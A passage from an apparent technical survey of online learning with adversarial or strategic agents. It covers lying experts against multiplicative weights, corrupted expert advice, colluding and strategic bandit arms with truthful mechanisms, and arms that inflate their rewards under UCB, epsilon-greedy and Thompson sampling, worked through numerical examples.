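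| Day | Honest forecaster | X's call | Site's loss with X | X's share afterwards | Y's call | Site's loss with Y | Y's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | lie | 0.50 | 0.33 | lie | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | right | lie | 0.33 | 0.20 | lie | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 3 | wrong | truth | 0.80 | 0.33 | lie | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | wrong | lie | 1.00 | 0.33 | lie | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 5 | right | lie | 0.33 | 0.20 | lie | 0.20 | 0.11 |
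| 6 | right | lie | 0.20 | 0.11 | lie | 0.11 | 0.06 |

By telling the truth on day 3, X does 0.20 less damage that day. It has more than made up for this by day 6, when the site's total loss is 3.17 with X and 3.14 with Y, and X still has nearly twice Y's share. But X was lucky that the honest forecaster made a mistake on day 3. If the honest forecaster had been right, X would have gained nothing by telling the truth.

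### Attackers who plan in advance

Etesami and colleagues first considered an offline attacker, who chooses all the days to lie in advance and so can't respond to whether the honest forecaster has been right or wrong. They proved that lying every day is almost optimal for this attacker. Over T days, the expected loss under the best offline plan is at most 1 + O(√(ln T / T)) times the expected loss under constant lying, and this factor tends to 1 as T grows.

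They conclude that multiplicative weights is "not very robust", since a naive attacker can do almost as much harm as a sophisticated one. But that harm is very small. A constant liar soon has almost no weight, and the site then does as well as the honest forecaster, who is wrong on (1 − μ)T days on average. With ε = 0.5, constant lying adds at most 1.26 to the site's total loss, however long the lying continues. In their simulations, which use ε = 1/e, the site does visibly worse with a constant liar than with two honest forecasters of equal accuracy, but by their formula that difference is at most about 0.96 in total. The theorem is better read as good news for the site, because an attacker who can't adapt adds nothing to its long-run average loss.

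Over a short horizon, the attacker can do slightly better than constant lying. If μ is 0.8, it can lie once, tell the truth four times, repeat this pattern for the first half of the period and lie throughout the second half. Each lie lowers its weight by 0.8 of a step on average, and four truthful reports regain the same amount, so its share of the total weight stays near one half until the final run of lies. For periods of 10 to 26 days, Etesami and colleagues found that such plans came very close to the optimum and sometimes matched it.

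### Attackers who react

An online attacker sees the honest forecaster's past predictions, so it knows its own share of the total weight before each decision. Etesami and colleagues compute its best policy by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last day. On that day the attacker always lies, because it no longer needs credibility. On each earlier day, it chooses between lying and telling the truth by adding the immediate harm of each to the expected later harm from the share it would then hold.

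The number of possible histories doubles every day, but a step down in weight cancels a step up, so after k days the attacker's share can take only about 2k values. For T days, the whole calculation takes at most on the order of T³ operations. In the simulations, the online attacker's advantage over offline plans grew with the number of days.

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, showed that this advantage is proportional to the length of the game. They bounded the site's average daily loss under the best online attack. In the long run it is at most 1 − μ², and at least

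1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g(ρ)),

where ρ is the attacker's starting share. The upper bound comes from a differential equation that approximates the dynamic program over long periods. The lower bound comes from a very simple attack: lie whenever the share is ρ, and tell the truth whenever it is g(ρ).

With μ = 0.8, ε = 0.5 and equal starting weights, the attacker lies when its share of the weight is one half and tells the truth when its share is one third. It lies on a fifth of days. The site's expected loss is 0.6 on a lying day and 0.133 on a truthful one, or 0.227 on average, compared with 0.2 if it followed the honest forecaster alone. The attacker and the honest forecaster are each wrong on one day in five, but the attacker raises the site's loss because its errors all fall on days when its share is higher.

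The upper bound in this example is 0.36, well above the lower bound. For equal starting weights, the lower bound is the exact long-run value. Relative to the baseline of 1 − μ, the attacker on average gains ρ for each step down caused by a lie and loses ρ for each step up caused by a true call. A round trip from ρ to g(ρ) and back therefore yields ρ − g(ρ). A fraction μ of lies lead to steps down and a fraction 1 − μ of true calls lead to steps up, so no policy can average more than μ(1 − μ) round trips a day. With equal starting weights, the largest available step is the one that starts at one half. Over 1,000 days, the site's loss under the best attack is therefore about 227, well below the 360 that the upper bound allows.

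### Fixed learning rates and the regret bound

Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that classical multiplicative weights "cannot resist" a malicious expert. This seems to contradict the classical guarantee that, in the long run, the site does as well as the honest forecaster, whatever the attacker reports.

The fixed learning rate explains this. The classical bound on the site's loss is (1 + η)m + (ln K)/η, where m is the best expert's loss. If η stays at 0.5 as the number of days T grows, the bound allows the site to lose 0.5m more than the best expert, or 0.1 a day when the best expert is wrong on a fifth of days. The attack adds 0.027 a day to the site's loss, which is consistent with the theorem. Regret grows more slowly than T only if η shrinks as T increases.

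For small η, the attack gains about μ(1 − μ)η/4 per day. Suppose the site will run for a known T = 10,000 days and sets η to √(ln 2 / T), or about 0.0083. Alternating between lies and truth then gains the attacker only about 3 in total. Lying constantly does more harm, about 83, because the site is slow to reduce the liar's initial weight. No attack can raise the site's expected loss more than about 87 above the honest forecaster's, compared with about 268 when η is 0.5. Over a million days, the limits are about 870 with η reset for the longer run and about 26,700 with η at 0.5.

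### Two ways to shrink the learning rate

A site that doesn't know how long it will run can lower its learning rate as it goes. Bayraktar and colleagues propose a rate of √(8 ln 2 / t) on day t and call the resulting rule adaptive multiplicative weights. It is a form of Hedge because it uses exponential weights. They use a standard regret bound to prove that the site's total loss over T days exceeds the honest forecaster's by at most √(2T ln 2) plus a small constant, or about 118 over 10,000 days. The average daily loss therefore tends to 1 − μ. No rule of this kind can guarantee a lower average, because an expert who lies every day already forces that average loss.

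This argument depends on how the site applies the changing rate. There are two natural versions of Hedge with a decreasing rate:

- In follow the regularized leader, the weight on day t is exp(−η_t × total past loss), so today's rate applies to the expert's whole record.
- In online mirror descent, the site takes yesterday's weight and multiplies it by exp(−η × yesterday's loss), using the rate for that day. Early losses keep the larger rates they had at the time.

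The names refer to two general methods of online optimisation. The first chooses the weights that minimise past loss plus a penalty for concentrating on too few experts, and the second takes a limited step away from the current weights. The two versions are identical when the learning rate is constant.

The regret theorem used in the proof covers follow the regularized leader, but Bayraktar and colleagues write the update as online mirror descent, for which the conclusion fails. For example, with μ = 0.8 over 10,000 days, an attacker can tell the truth for the first 6,400 days and lie for the remaining 3,600. By day 6,400, the honest forecaster has made about 1,280 more mistakes than the attacker. Under follow the regularized leader, the attacker loses this lead after about 1,600 lies. Mirror descent instead weights each mistake by the learning rate on the day it occurs. Because that rate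 falls over time, the attacker's later lies count less than the honest forecaster's early mistakes, and the attacker keeps most of the weight for nearly all of the 3,600 days. The site's total loss is roughly 3,500, compared with 2,000 for the honest forecaster. As the period grows, the average daily loss under this attack tends to 1 − μ², or 0.36. To get the protection claimed in the paper, a site must therefore recompute each weight from the expert's full record.

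### Corrupted expert advice

Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, found a similar contrast between the two versions in a different model. Each expert's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the best expert's average loss is lower than any other's by at least a gap Δ. An adversary then alters the losses the learner sees, but the learner still suffers the true losses. The corruption level C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any expert's loss in that round. Their example is a system that recommends content or advertisements, where malicious users distort the feedback but the operator cares about the other users.

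They proved that Hedge with a decreasing rate, in the follow the regularized leader version, has expected regret of order (ln K)/Δ + C for any number of rounds, without needing Δ or C as inputs. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, had already shown that the same rule is optimal without corruption, whereas Hedge with a constant rate set for a known horizon does not benefit from the easier data. It was not obvious that the result would hold under corruption, since a few false losses early on might mislead the learner long after the corruption ends.

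A simpler case, in which the learner knows Δ and fixes η at Δ/2, shows why the damage stays limited. Let R be the expected regret. The usual analysis of Hedge bounds regret on the observed losses by (ln K)/η plus η times a sum of squared differences between the best expert's losses and the others', weighted by the learner's probabilities. Each squared difference is at most 1 and counts only when the learner puts weight on an inferior expert, which costs at least Δ in expected regret. The sum is therefore at most R/Δ. Switching between observed and true losses changes the regret by at most 2C, so

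R ≤ (ln K)/η + 2C + (η/Δ)R.

With η = Δ/2, this gives R ≤ 4(ln K)/Δ + 4C. For ten experts, a gap of 0.1 and a corruption level of 100, the bound is about 492 for any number of rounds, while the worst-case bound grows with the number of rounds.

The linear dependence on C is unavoidable in this model. Suppose one of two experts always loses 0 and the other always loses 1, and the adversary makes both losses look like 0 for the first C rounds. The learner cannot distinguish the experts during those rounds, so its expected loss is C/2.

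A fixed learning rate works in this simple case because the adversary has a limited budget and one expert is clearly better than the rest. Neither condition holds in the two-expert model, where the online attacker can manipulate its calls for as long as the site runs and keeps its record level with the honest forecaster's, leaving no gap for the site to detect.

When there is no corruption, the mirror descent version is nearly as good as follow the regularized leader, but corruption can make its regret at least of order C/Δ, unless the gap Δ is extremely small. Amir and colleagues proved this with two experts and an adversary who uses the whole corruption budget C in the first C rounds, giving the better expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0.

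If C = 100 and Δ = 0.1, and random fluctuations are ignored, follow the regularized leader has to make up a deficit of 100 at 0.1 a round. It recovers after about 1,100 rounds, with a regret of about 110. Mirror descent takes its largest steps during the corrupted rounds and has to correct them with ever smaller ones, so it recovers at about round 12,100, with a regret of about 1,210. Simulations by Amir and colleagues show the same pattern for gaps between 0.05 and 0.4. Mirror descent did slightly better with no corruption and much worse with any.

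### Corrupted reports and corrupted observations

The model of Amir and colleagues best describes someone who tampers with the site's rainfall records. If the forecasters' own calls are false, the site's published forecast is worse too, and the true losses in the model no longer measure its performance. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, argues that regret should then use the losses after corruption. By this measure, Hedge with a decreasing rate has regret of order

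(ln K)/Δ + √(C(ln K)/Δ),

and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With the same ten experts and a gap of 0.1, raising C from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the second term by 10, where the earlier bound's C term grows a hundredfold. Ito describes this as the first theoretical evidence that these algorithms resist corruption better than simply following the expert with the lowest loss so far.

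The improvement comes partly from a more lenient benchmark, since the best expert's losses now include any corruption of its own reports. Belief regret can be larger by up to C. Under Ito's result, false reports can therefore still reduce a site's accuracy by an amount linear in C, but the learner adds comparatively little to that loss by following the wrong expert.

### More experts, and a learner that fights back

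The two-expert model has only one honest forecaster, so if the attacker always lies, the site's long-run error rate can't be lower than that forecaster's. Etesami and colleagues simulated one attacker against four honest forecasters and compared the results with a two-expert model in which the attacker started with a fifth of the weight. The losses almost matched when all four honest forecasters had an accuracy of 0.5. They matched less closely when the accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 with the same average.

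*Prediction against a limited adversary* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang, 2020) allows any number of experts and lets the learner play the best possible strategy. Each expert is right with a fixed probability that both sides know. Each round, the adversary chooses one expert and decides whether it will be right, without seeing the outcomes beforehand. There is no limit on the total corruption. The learner's regret still grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average extra loss per round goes to zero.

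In one example, two experts are perfect unless the adversary interferes, and a third is always wrong. Each round, the adversary picks one of the first two at random and makes it fail. The learner can't tell which to follow and is wrong half the time, but by chance one of the two makes fewer mistakes overall. The learner's expected regret against that expert is about 40 over 10,000 rounds. The long-run behaviour also depends on whether regret compares the learner only with the best expert or partly with the average of all the experts.

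The assumption that the attacker knows every outcome also matters a great deal. Etesami and colleagues show that an attacker with no information about an arbitrary sequence of outcomes can do no better, in the worst case, than toss a fair coin each day. But an attacker who knows the outcomes reveals information by lying. If the attacker lied every day, a learner that added the opposite of the attacker's call as a third forecaster would soon predict almost perfectly. The update rule in the two-expert model cannot add or remove forecasters. Etesami and colleagues leave a learner that detects and removes malicious experts to future work. They also leave attacks on upper confidence bound rules, the bandit counterpart, which other researchers were already studying through corrupted rewards.

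## 2019–2025: bandit arms that keep part of the reward

An arm that keeps part of its reward does so for its own gain, not to harm the learner, but the learner still loses whatever the arm keeps. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2019) studies this conflict as a game. In terms of the earlier example, the site announces its selection rule and then sends each day's readers to one travel insurer. That insurer privately sees the day's reward v, a number between 0 and 1 drawn from the insurer's own fixed distribution. It passes an amount x to the site and keeps v − x. The other insurers earn nothing that day, and the site sees only x. Each insurer tries to maximise the total it keeps over T days.

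If insurer A earns 1 on every day it is chosen and insurer B earns 0.8, A can compete by passing on slightly more than 0.8 to the site. A then wins nearly all the business, and the site receives about 0.8 a day. The insurers have another option that is much better for both of them.

### How the arms can pay almost nothing

Suppose first that each insurer earns 1 on every day the site chooses it, and that each can see how much the other passes on. The site runs EXP3 for 10,000 days, with an expected regret of at most 300.

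1. Each insurer passes on nothing as long as its rival does the same. EXP3 has no reason to prefer either, so it chooses each on about half the days, and each keeps about 5,000.
2. If an insurer sees its rival pass on anything, it passes on everything it earns from then on.
3. Suppose A breaks the agreement on day 1 to attract more business. B would then pass on 1 whenever chosen during the remaining 9,999 days. The regret guarantee gives the site at least 9,699 in expectation. The insurers earn only 10,000 in total, so A keeps at most 301.
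4. If A waits and breaks the agreement later, the same calculation applies from that day on. A can gain at most about 301 over what it would have kept by staying in the agreement.

This is an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that no insurer can gain more than an amount that grows more slowly than T by changing only its own strategy. The site receives nothing for 10,000 days. Its learning rule enforces the agreement, because a no-regret learner soon moves to whichever insurer pays more. Carrying out the threat costs B little, since neither insurer could keep much in a price war anyway.

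The equal split can hold even if the insurers aren't equally good. If A earns 1 and B earns 0.8, A keeps about 5,000 by sharing the days equally. It could keep at most 0.2 a day plus the site's regret, or about 2,300 in total, by outbidding B. If B earned only 0.4, A could keep nearly 6,000 by outbidding it, so the equal split would no longer hold. With more insurers, each one's share is smaller, so the equal split holds only if the best insurer's lead over the next best is smaller too.

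Braverman and colleagues proved that for every algorithm with low regret in the adversarial setting, there are reward distributions and an approximate equilibrium in which the learner's total reward grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. This holds even if arms see only which arm the learner chose and not how much reward it passed on. Two arms can still coordinate by tracking how often each has been chosen. The arm chosen less often so far passes on a tiny amount and the other passes on nothing, which draws the learner back towards an even split. If one arm gets far ahead, the other concludes that the leader has been passing on too much and starts to compete in earnest.

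*Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) showed that arms can reach a similar equilibrium when the information they need is not public, if they share it with one another. The difficulty is designing a way to communicate that gives the arms a reason to tell each other the truth.

The no-regret guarantee still holds. If every insurer offers nothing every day, the best single insurer also yields nothing, so regret is zero. This comparison doesn't include the payments insurers would have made under a different selection rule, much as ordinary regret didn't measure the harm when every forecaster shaded its rain forecast.

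The theorem shows that a bad equilibrium exists but does not show that the arms will reach it, and the insurers could also settle on the competitive outcome. It covers only learners with an adversarial guarantee, such as EXP3, so it excludes upper confidence bound rules, which assume independent rewards.

### A second-price auction among the arms

To make the arms compete, Braverman and colleagues replaced the standard learner with a mechanism based on a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In the paper's first version, from 2017, every arm knows its own mean reward. The learner tries each arm once and treats the amount it passes on as a bid. The highest bidder gets nearly all the remaining rounds, but the learner stops choosing it if it passes on anything other than the second-highest bid in any of them.

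Suppose three insurers have mean rewards of 0.9 (A), 0.7 (B) and 0.4 (C). If they bid honestly, A wins, passes on 0.7 a day and keeps 0.2 on average. Over 10,000 days the site receives about 7,000. A would pay the same price if it bid 0.75, and would lose the business to B if it bid 0.65. B could win by bidding 0.95, but would then have to pass on 0.9 a day while earning 0.7. After its regular days, A gets one more day on which it may keep everything. That day is worth 0.9 to A, so A has no reason to hold back the 0.7 due on the last regular day.

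In an ordinary auction a losing bid costs nothing, but here an insurer has to pass on its opening bid whether it wins or not. The mechanism compensates each insurer with a few extra days at the end, on which it keeps all it earns. An insurer that bid w gets u + ln w such days, where u is a constant large enough to keep this number positive. The learner rounds at random to make the average come out right. An insurer with mean μ therefore expects

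μ(u + ln w) − w

from its bid and the extra days together, apart from what it earns on the opening day itself. The derivative with respect to w is μ/w − 1, which is zero at w = μ, so honesty is best. With u = 2, B expects 0.450 from bidding its true mean of 0.7, against 0.415 from bidding 0.5 and 0.428 from bidding 0.89. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for an insurer whatever the others do.

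However, this mechanism gives B very little reason to be honest. If B bids 0.5 instead of 0.7, it loses about 0.04 over the 10,000 days, while A's price falls to 0.5 a day and the site loses about 2,000. Because B loses so little, this is also an approximate equilibrium. The published 2019 version has a stronger guarantee. In every approximate Nash equilibrium of the kind used in the collusion theorem, the learner receives μ2·T minus an amount that grows more slowly than T, where μ2 is the second-highest mean. The guarantee also holds when some or all of the arms pass on everything they earn.

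### Why the benchmark is the second-best arm

If the insurers were honest, the site could hope for 0.9 a day, the mean of the best one. Braverman and colleagues showed that with strategic arms, no mechanism can guarantee more than μ2, the second-highest mean, per round in the worst case. A only needs to look slightly better than B to be the best choice, and the site can't tell an insurer worth 0.9 that passes on 0.71 from one worth 0.71 that passes on everything.

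The limit applies to a site that knows nothing about the insurers in advance. If it knew that A earned about 0.9, it could demand 0.85 a day and refuse anything less. Without that knowledge, the site's guarantee depends on the second-best insurer. If B and C both had means of 0.1, the guarantee would be only 0.1 a day, however good A was.

The benchmark also depends on the arms' objective. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2020) studies arms that spend a budget to look better than they are. These arms care only about being chosen and have no reason to keep any reward, so the paper could measure regret against the best arm's mean.

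### When an arm cannot pay more than it received

The auction requires A to pass on exactly 0.7 every day. If A earns 1 on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth, it has to go into debt on the tenth. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, rule this out by requiring x to be no more than v in every round. Their example is an online shop that can conceal a sale but can't invent one.

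Under this restriction the learner has to estimate an arm's mean over many rounds instead of reading it from one payment. The earlier approach, once adapted, tries each arm a fixed number of times, n, and then commits to the best. The arms know they will get these n rounds however little they pass on, so the bonus that keeps them honest has to grow in proportion to n. The estimates are off by about 1/√n, which can add T/√n to the regret over the remaining rounds. Balancing the bonus against this loss gives n of order T^(2/3) and regret of the same order.

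Ben Yahmed and colleagues reduce the regret with a three-stage version of successive elimination, an established bandit algorithm that drops arms once there is enough evidence that they are weak.

1. The learner chooses the remaining arms in turn. After each full rotation, it drops any arm whose average payment is below the leader's by at least 2√(2 ln T / n), where n is now the number of times it has chosen each remaining arm.
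2. When one arm is left, the learner chooses it for the rest of the game, and checks that its average payment doesn't fall clearly below both its own earlier average and the runner-up's. If it does, the learner ends the game and withholds that arm's bonus.
3. At the end, the learner pays the bonuses. A dropped arm receives 16 ln T divided by the gap between the leader's average payment and its own. The winner gets back everything it passed on above the runner-up's average. Each arm also gets a refund of one late payment.

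The table applies this to the same three insurers over 10,000 days, assuming honest reports and ignoring random fluctuations and the small refunds.

| Insurer | Mean reward | Days chosen | Passed on | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 7,863 | 7,077 | 1,573 |
| B | 0.7 | 1,842 | 1,289 | 737 |
| C | 0.4 | 295 | 118 | 295 |

After paying the bonuses, the site has about 5,880, which is 1,120 less than the benchmark of 7,000. Most of that difference is the bonuses to B and C. Over a million days the difference would be about 1,680, so it grows by half while T^(2/3) grows more than twentyfold.

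### Why honesty is best at every point in the game

If B keeps part of its reward, its gap to A widens, so the site drops B sooner and pays it a smaller bonus. For example, if B keeps 0.1 a day, the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3 and B lasts about 819 days instead of 1,842. B then keeps 82 and receives a bonus of 491, for a total of 573. It would get 737 if it were honest.

Similar arithmetic holds for any gap. If an honest arm would trail the leader by g and it keeps s a round, the learner drops it after about 8 ln T / (g + s)² turns. Its total gain is then about

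8 ln T · s/(g + s)² + 16 ln T/(g + s),

which is highest at s = 0. The bonus is just one part of the incentive, because the threat of early elimination limits how much a dishonest arm can collect. This is why the learner can afford smaller bonuses than it would need with a fixed trial period.

A gains nothing from small deceptions, because each unit it keeps reduces its bonus by one unit. A large deception loses it the bonus and the remaining days. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is dominant in every subgame, meaning that from any round onwards, an arm can't do better than pass on everything, whatever it has done before and whatever the other arms do.

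This result depends on the ban on overpayment, the same restriction that makes the earlier mechanism expensive. If B could pass on 0.75 a day while earning 0.7, it would shrink its gap to 0.15 and last about 3,275 days. It would lose 164 on the overpayments but raise its bonus to 982, for a net gain of 819, which is more than it gets by being honest.

### Regret with the bonuses counted

Ben Yahmed and colleagues define regret as μ2·T minus the learner's total receipts, plus all the bonuses it pays. With truthful arms, numbered from best to worst, this regret is of order

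Σ (ln T)/(μ1 − μk) for k ≥ 2, plus Σ (ln T)/(μ2 − μk) for k ≥ 3.

Successive elimination with honest arms and no bonuses already has regret of the order of the first sum. The second sum comes from estimating the runner-up's mean, which sets the price the winner pays. If the gaps between the means are very small, these sums no longer give a useful bound, but the regret is still at most of order √(KT ln T).

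Another result covers untruthful arms that each keep at most M in total. Regret grows with M, but it is measured against the second-highest mean reward that the arms pass on. When the second-best arm withholds reward, this benchmark falls, so low regret is less informative about the learner's income.

The paper's simulation used six arms over 10,000 rounds and averaged 100 runs. Regret was highest when arms kept random fractions of their rewards. It was lower when all arms were truthful, and slightly lower again when only the two best were truthful and the rest passed on nothing, because the learner could drop the weak arms sooner. The program fixed the arms' strategies in advance, so the simulation illustrates the regret bounds but does little to test whether self-interested arms would choose honesty.

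### What each result assumes

| | Collusion against a no-regret learner | Second-price mechanism | Successive elimination with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What arms see | Which arm the learner chose; in a stronger version also what it passed on | Which arm the learner chose, and the winner's price | Which arm the learner chose |
| What an arm may pass on | Amounts up to its reward are enough | Any amount, even more than its reward | At most its reward |
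| Reward for honesty | None | Extra rounds | Payments at the end |
| Equilibrium | One approximate Nash equilibrium | Dominant strategies; in the 2019 version, every approximate Nash equilibrium | Truth dominant in every subgame |
| Learner's total | Grows more slowly than T | About μ2·T | About μ2·T, after bonuses |

Both mechanisms assume that the learner can commit to its rule for the whole game, even if it would benefit from breaking a promise at the end. Neither guarantee covers side payments between arms. In the three-insurer example with bonuses, B would give up about 510 by passing on nothing. C would then set A's price at 0.4, and A would gain more than 3,000. If A paid B 1,000 to do this, both would be better off at the site's expense. Roughgarden and Schrijvers had shown that colluding forecasters gain nothing under their truthful updates, but that result does not hold when one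 arm's report sets another's price.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave open whether a suitable bonus could make an upper confidence bound rule truthful in this game. They suspect that it would be difficult, because earlier work on truthful bandit mechanisms suggests that the learner must gather information and use it in separate rounds, whereas upper confidence bound rules do both at once.

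## 2019–2021: upper confidence bound and other bandit rules against arms that inflate their rewards

Feng and colleagues worked out how much arms can gain by inflating their rewards under three standard bandit rules, including upper confidence bound, when the arms' only goal is to be chosen. Their example is a site such as Yelp that recommends one restaurant to each user and learns from the ratings. A restaurant can raise its ratings with discounts and free dishes, but it can't afford to give them to everyone.

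### The manipulation budget

Each of the K arms has its own fixed reward distribution. When the learner pulls an arm, the arm sees its true reward and may add any amount to it before the learner sees the total. An arm can change only its own rewards, and arm i's changes over all T rounds can total at most B_i, its manipulation budget. Each arm decides how much to add using only its own history, and tries to maximise the expected number of times the learner pulls it.

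The learner's regret is calculated from true rewards, so it excludes any inflation, such as the increase in a restaurant's rating from a free dessert. B is the sum of the budgets of all arms except the best one. Feng and colleagues give the best arm no budget, because any sensible use of a budget would only lead the learner to pull that arm more often.

### Why inflation wears off

If an arm has added a total of B_i to its rewards over n pulls, its observed average is B_i/n higher than the average of its unaltered rewards. The arm can choose when to use its budget, but once the budget is gone, each further pull increases n and shrinks this difference.

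Feng and colleagues analyse a version of the upper confidence bound rule in which an arm's index is its observed average plus 3σ√(ln T / n). Here σ measures how noisy the rewards are, and a value of one half is enough for any rewards between 0 and 1. If an arm's true mean is Δ below the best arm's, the learner pulls it only when inflation, the exploration bonus and luck together make up the difference.

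- After 3B_i/Δ pulls, inflation covers at most a third of the gap.
- After 81σ² (ln T)/Δ² pulls, the bonus covers at most another third.
- Luck then has to supply the rest, through a run of good rewards for this arm or bad ones for the best arm. For any given numbers of pulls, the probability of this is at most 2/T^4.5.

The expected number of pulls is therefore at most

max{3B_i/Δ, 81σ² (ln T)/Δ²} + 3.

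Each pull adds the gap Δ to the learner's regret, so Δ cancels out of the first term and the arm's budget adds at most 3B_i to the regret. An arm with a larger gap adds more regret per pull but gets fewer pulls from the same budget.

For example, two restaurants might have average ratings of 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gap Δ of 0.2. The weaker one has a budget B of 10, enough to change ten ratings from 0 to 1. With all ten changed, its observed average is about 0.9 after 20 recommendations, 0.6 after 50 and 0.5 after 100. A rule based only on averages would stop favouring it after B/Δ = 50 recommendations. The exploration bonus makes the effect last somewhat longer. The table shows the result over 10,000 rounds for several budgets, ignoring random fluctuations, next to the bound that Feng and colleagues proved.

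| Budget of the weaker restaurant | Times recommended | Regret | Proven bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 342 | 68 | 934 |
| 10 | 418 | 84 | 934 |
| 100 | 977 | 195 | 934 |
| 500 | 2,938 | 588 | 1,502 |

With a budget of 10, the weaker restaurant gains 76 recommendations, and the site loses about 15. The site loses about 1.5 per unit of budget at first and about 1 per unit when the budget is large. The proven bound is much higher because its logarithmic term has a large constant, and it doesn't change with the budget until the budget exceeds about 311.

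The rule's average regret goes to zero only if the budget B grows more slowly than T. With a budget of 2,000 over the same 10,000 rounds, for example, the weaker restaurant could add 0.2 to every rating, never look worse than its rival, and get about 80% of the recommendations.

### The same order of regret for three rules

Feng and colleagues proved similar bounds for two randomised rules. ε-greedy usually pulls the arm with the highest observed average, but with a small probability ε, which falls in proportion to 1/t, it picks an arm at random. Thompson sampling draws a random number for each arm from a normal distribution centred on the arm's observed average, with variance 1/n, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Draws for arms with few pulls vary more, so the learner keeps trying those arms.

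| Rule | Bound on regret, summed over all arms except the best |
|---|---|
| Upper confidence bounds | max{3B_i, 81σ² (ln T)/Δ_i} + 1 + 3Δ_i |
| ε-greedy | 3B_i + O((ln T)/Δ_i) |
| Thompson sampling | max{6B_i, 72σ² (ln T)/Δ_i} + O((ln T)/Δ_i) |

For fixed gaps, all three bounds are of order max{B, K ln T}. All three rules rely on observed averages, so the same dilution occurs in each. The ε-greedy bound requires setting the exploration rate using the smallest gap, which the learner usually doesn't know.

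These bounds hold however the arms use their budgets, even if a single adversary controls all the weaker arms, and even if some arms lower their own rewards. Feng and colleagues add that others have applied their results to sites that pay users to try unfamiliar options. Users who are paid tend to give higher ratings, and the analysis treats this bias as another form of inflation, which may also raise the best arm's ratings.

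### When an arm should spend its budget

Under upper confidence bounds, an arm does best to spend its whole budget the first time the learner pulls it. Feng and colleagues call this lump sum investing and prove that it is a dominant strategy from any round onwards.

This is not obvious, because an arm that uses its budget early gets a burst of pulls, which shrink its exploration bonus and dilute its inflation while its rivals still have large bonuses and unused budgets. An arm might hope to do better by waiting until its rivals' bonuses have shrunk and their budgets are used up.

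The proof compares two copies of the game, one in which a restaurant uses its whole budget for inflating ratings at once and one in which it follows some other plan. Each restaurant's nth true rating is the same in both copies. Because the rule is deterministic and the rivals respond only to their own histories, the rivals receive their recommendations in the same order in both copies, although the restaurant's own recommendations may fall at different points in between. Suppose that after some round the restaurant has had equally many recommendations in both copies. Its rivals' records are then identical too. The only difference is that the restaurant has added at least as much to its ratings in the first copy, so its index there is at least as high. If the site recommends the restaurant next in the second copy, it must also do so in the first. The restaurant therefore never has fewer recommendations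 in the first copy than in the second.

When all the weaker arms play this way, the regret is at least

Δ_min · Σ B_i/(2Δ_i) − O((ln T)/Δ_min),

where Δ_min is the smallest gap. With one weaker arm, the first term is B/2. For large budgets, the regret therefore lies between roughly B/2 and 3B, and the assumption that arms act in their own interest doesn't improve on the worst case by more than a constant factor. If rewards have an upper limit, as star ratings do, the best strategy is to raise every reward to the limit until the budget runs out. This weakens the lower bound only by a term of order ln T.

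The comparison fails for ε-greedy and Thompson sampling because the arms' records no longer determine the next choice. A random exploration round can pull any rival at any time, so the rivals may be pulled in a different order in each copy. Feng and colleagues showed that lump sum investing produces the same lower bound against these rules, but could not show that it is an equilibrium. The arms' best strategies against these rules might do less harm than the upper bounds allow.

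### Simulated arms that spend everything at once

Feng and colleagues tested all three rules on three arms with normally distributed rewards. The means were 5, 8 and 10, the standard deviation was 1, and each run lasted 10,000 rounds. Every arm with a budget used all of it on its first pull. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

In the first experiment, each of the two weaker arms had a budget of 0, 10 or 100. With 0 or 10, most of the regret came from the usual logarithmic growth. With 100, the regret rose quickly and then levelled off as the effect of the inflation faded. This shape follows from the dilution argument. A budget of 100 gets the arm with a gap of 5 about 20 extra pulls and the arm with a gap of 2 about 50, which in each case adds about 100 to the learner's regret.

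The second experiment varied the total budget and how it was divided. Either the weaker arms shared it equally, the weakest arm had all of it, or all arms, including the best, had equal budgets. Regret rose roughly in proportion to the weaker arms' total budget. Giving the best arm a budget made little difference, because the learner pulls that arm so often that its inflation soon disappears. Simulations with rewards between 0 and 1 gave similar results.

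In the simulations, Thompson sampling had lower regret than the other two rules. But the arms all used a strategy known to be best only against upper confidence bounds, so this result doesn't show how Thompson sampling would do against arms using a strategy designed to exploit it.

### Choosing several arms at once

In *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2021) extend the model to a learner that chooses a set of arms each round and sees the reward of each one. Their main example is a platform that picks several workers to label data, where workers may misreport to get more work. Finding the best set can be computationally hard even when the learner knows every arm's mean, so they measure regret against what an approximate method could achieve.

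Their rule requires the learner to know B_max, the largest budget of any arm. It adds B_max/n to the index of an arm that has been pulled n times, which boosts an honest arm by as much as the largest budget could boost a dishonest arm with the same number of pulls. The regret is at most of order m ln T + m·B_max, where m is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds.

The 2020 paper by Feng and colleagues gives bounds that hold for budgets of any size, and its learner does not need to know how much each arm has spent so far. The term for past spending in its index is the inflation already contained in the observed average. Dong and colleagues present their work as an advance on this paper, mistakenly saying that it assumes the learner knows past spending and that it covers only constant budgets. When the learner chooses one arm at a time, their bound is no better than the earlier one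 for large budgets. For two restaurants and a budget of 500, their bound exceeds the 2,000 that the site could lose in the worst case, while the bound for the ordinary rule is 1,502.

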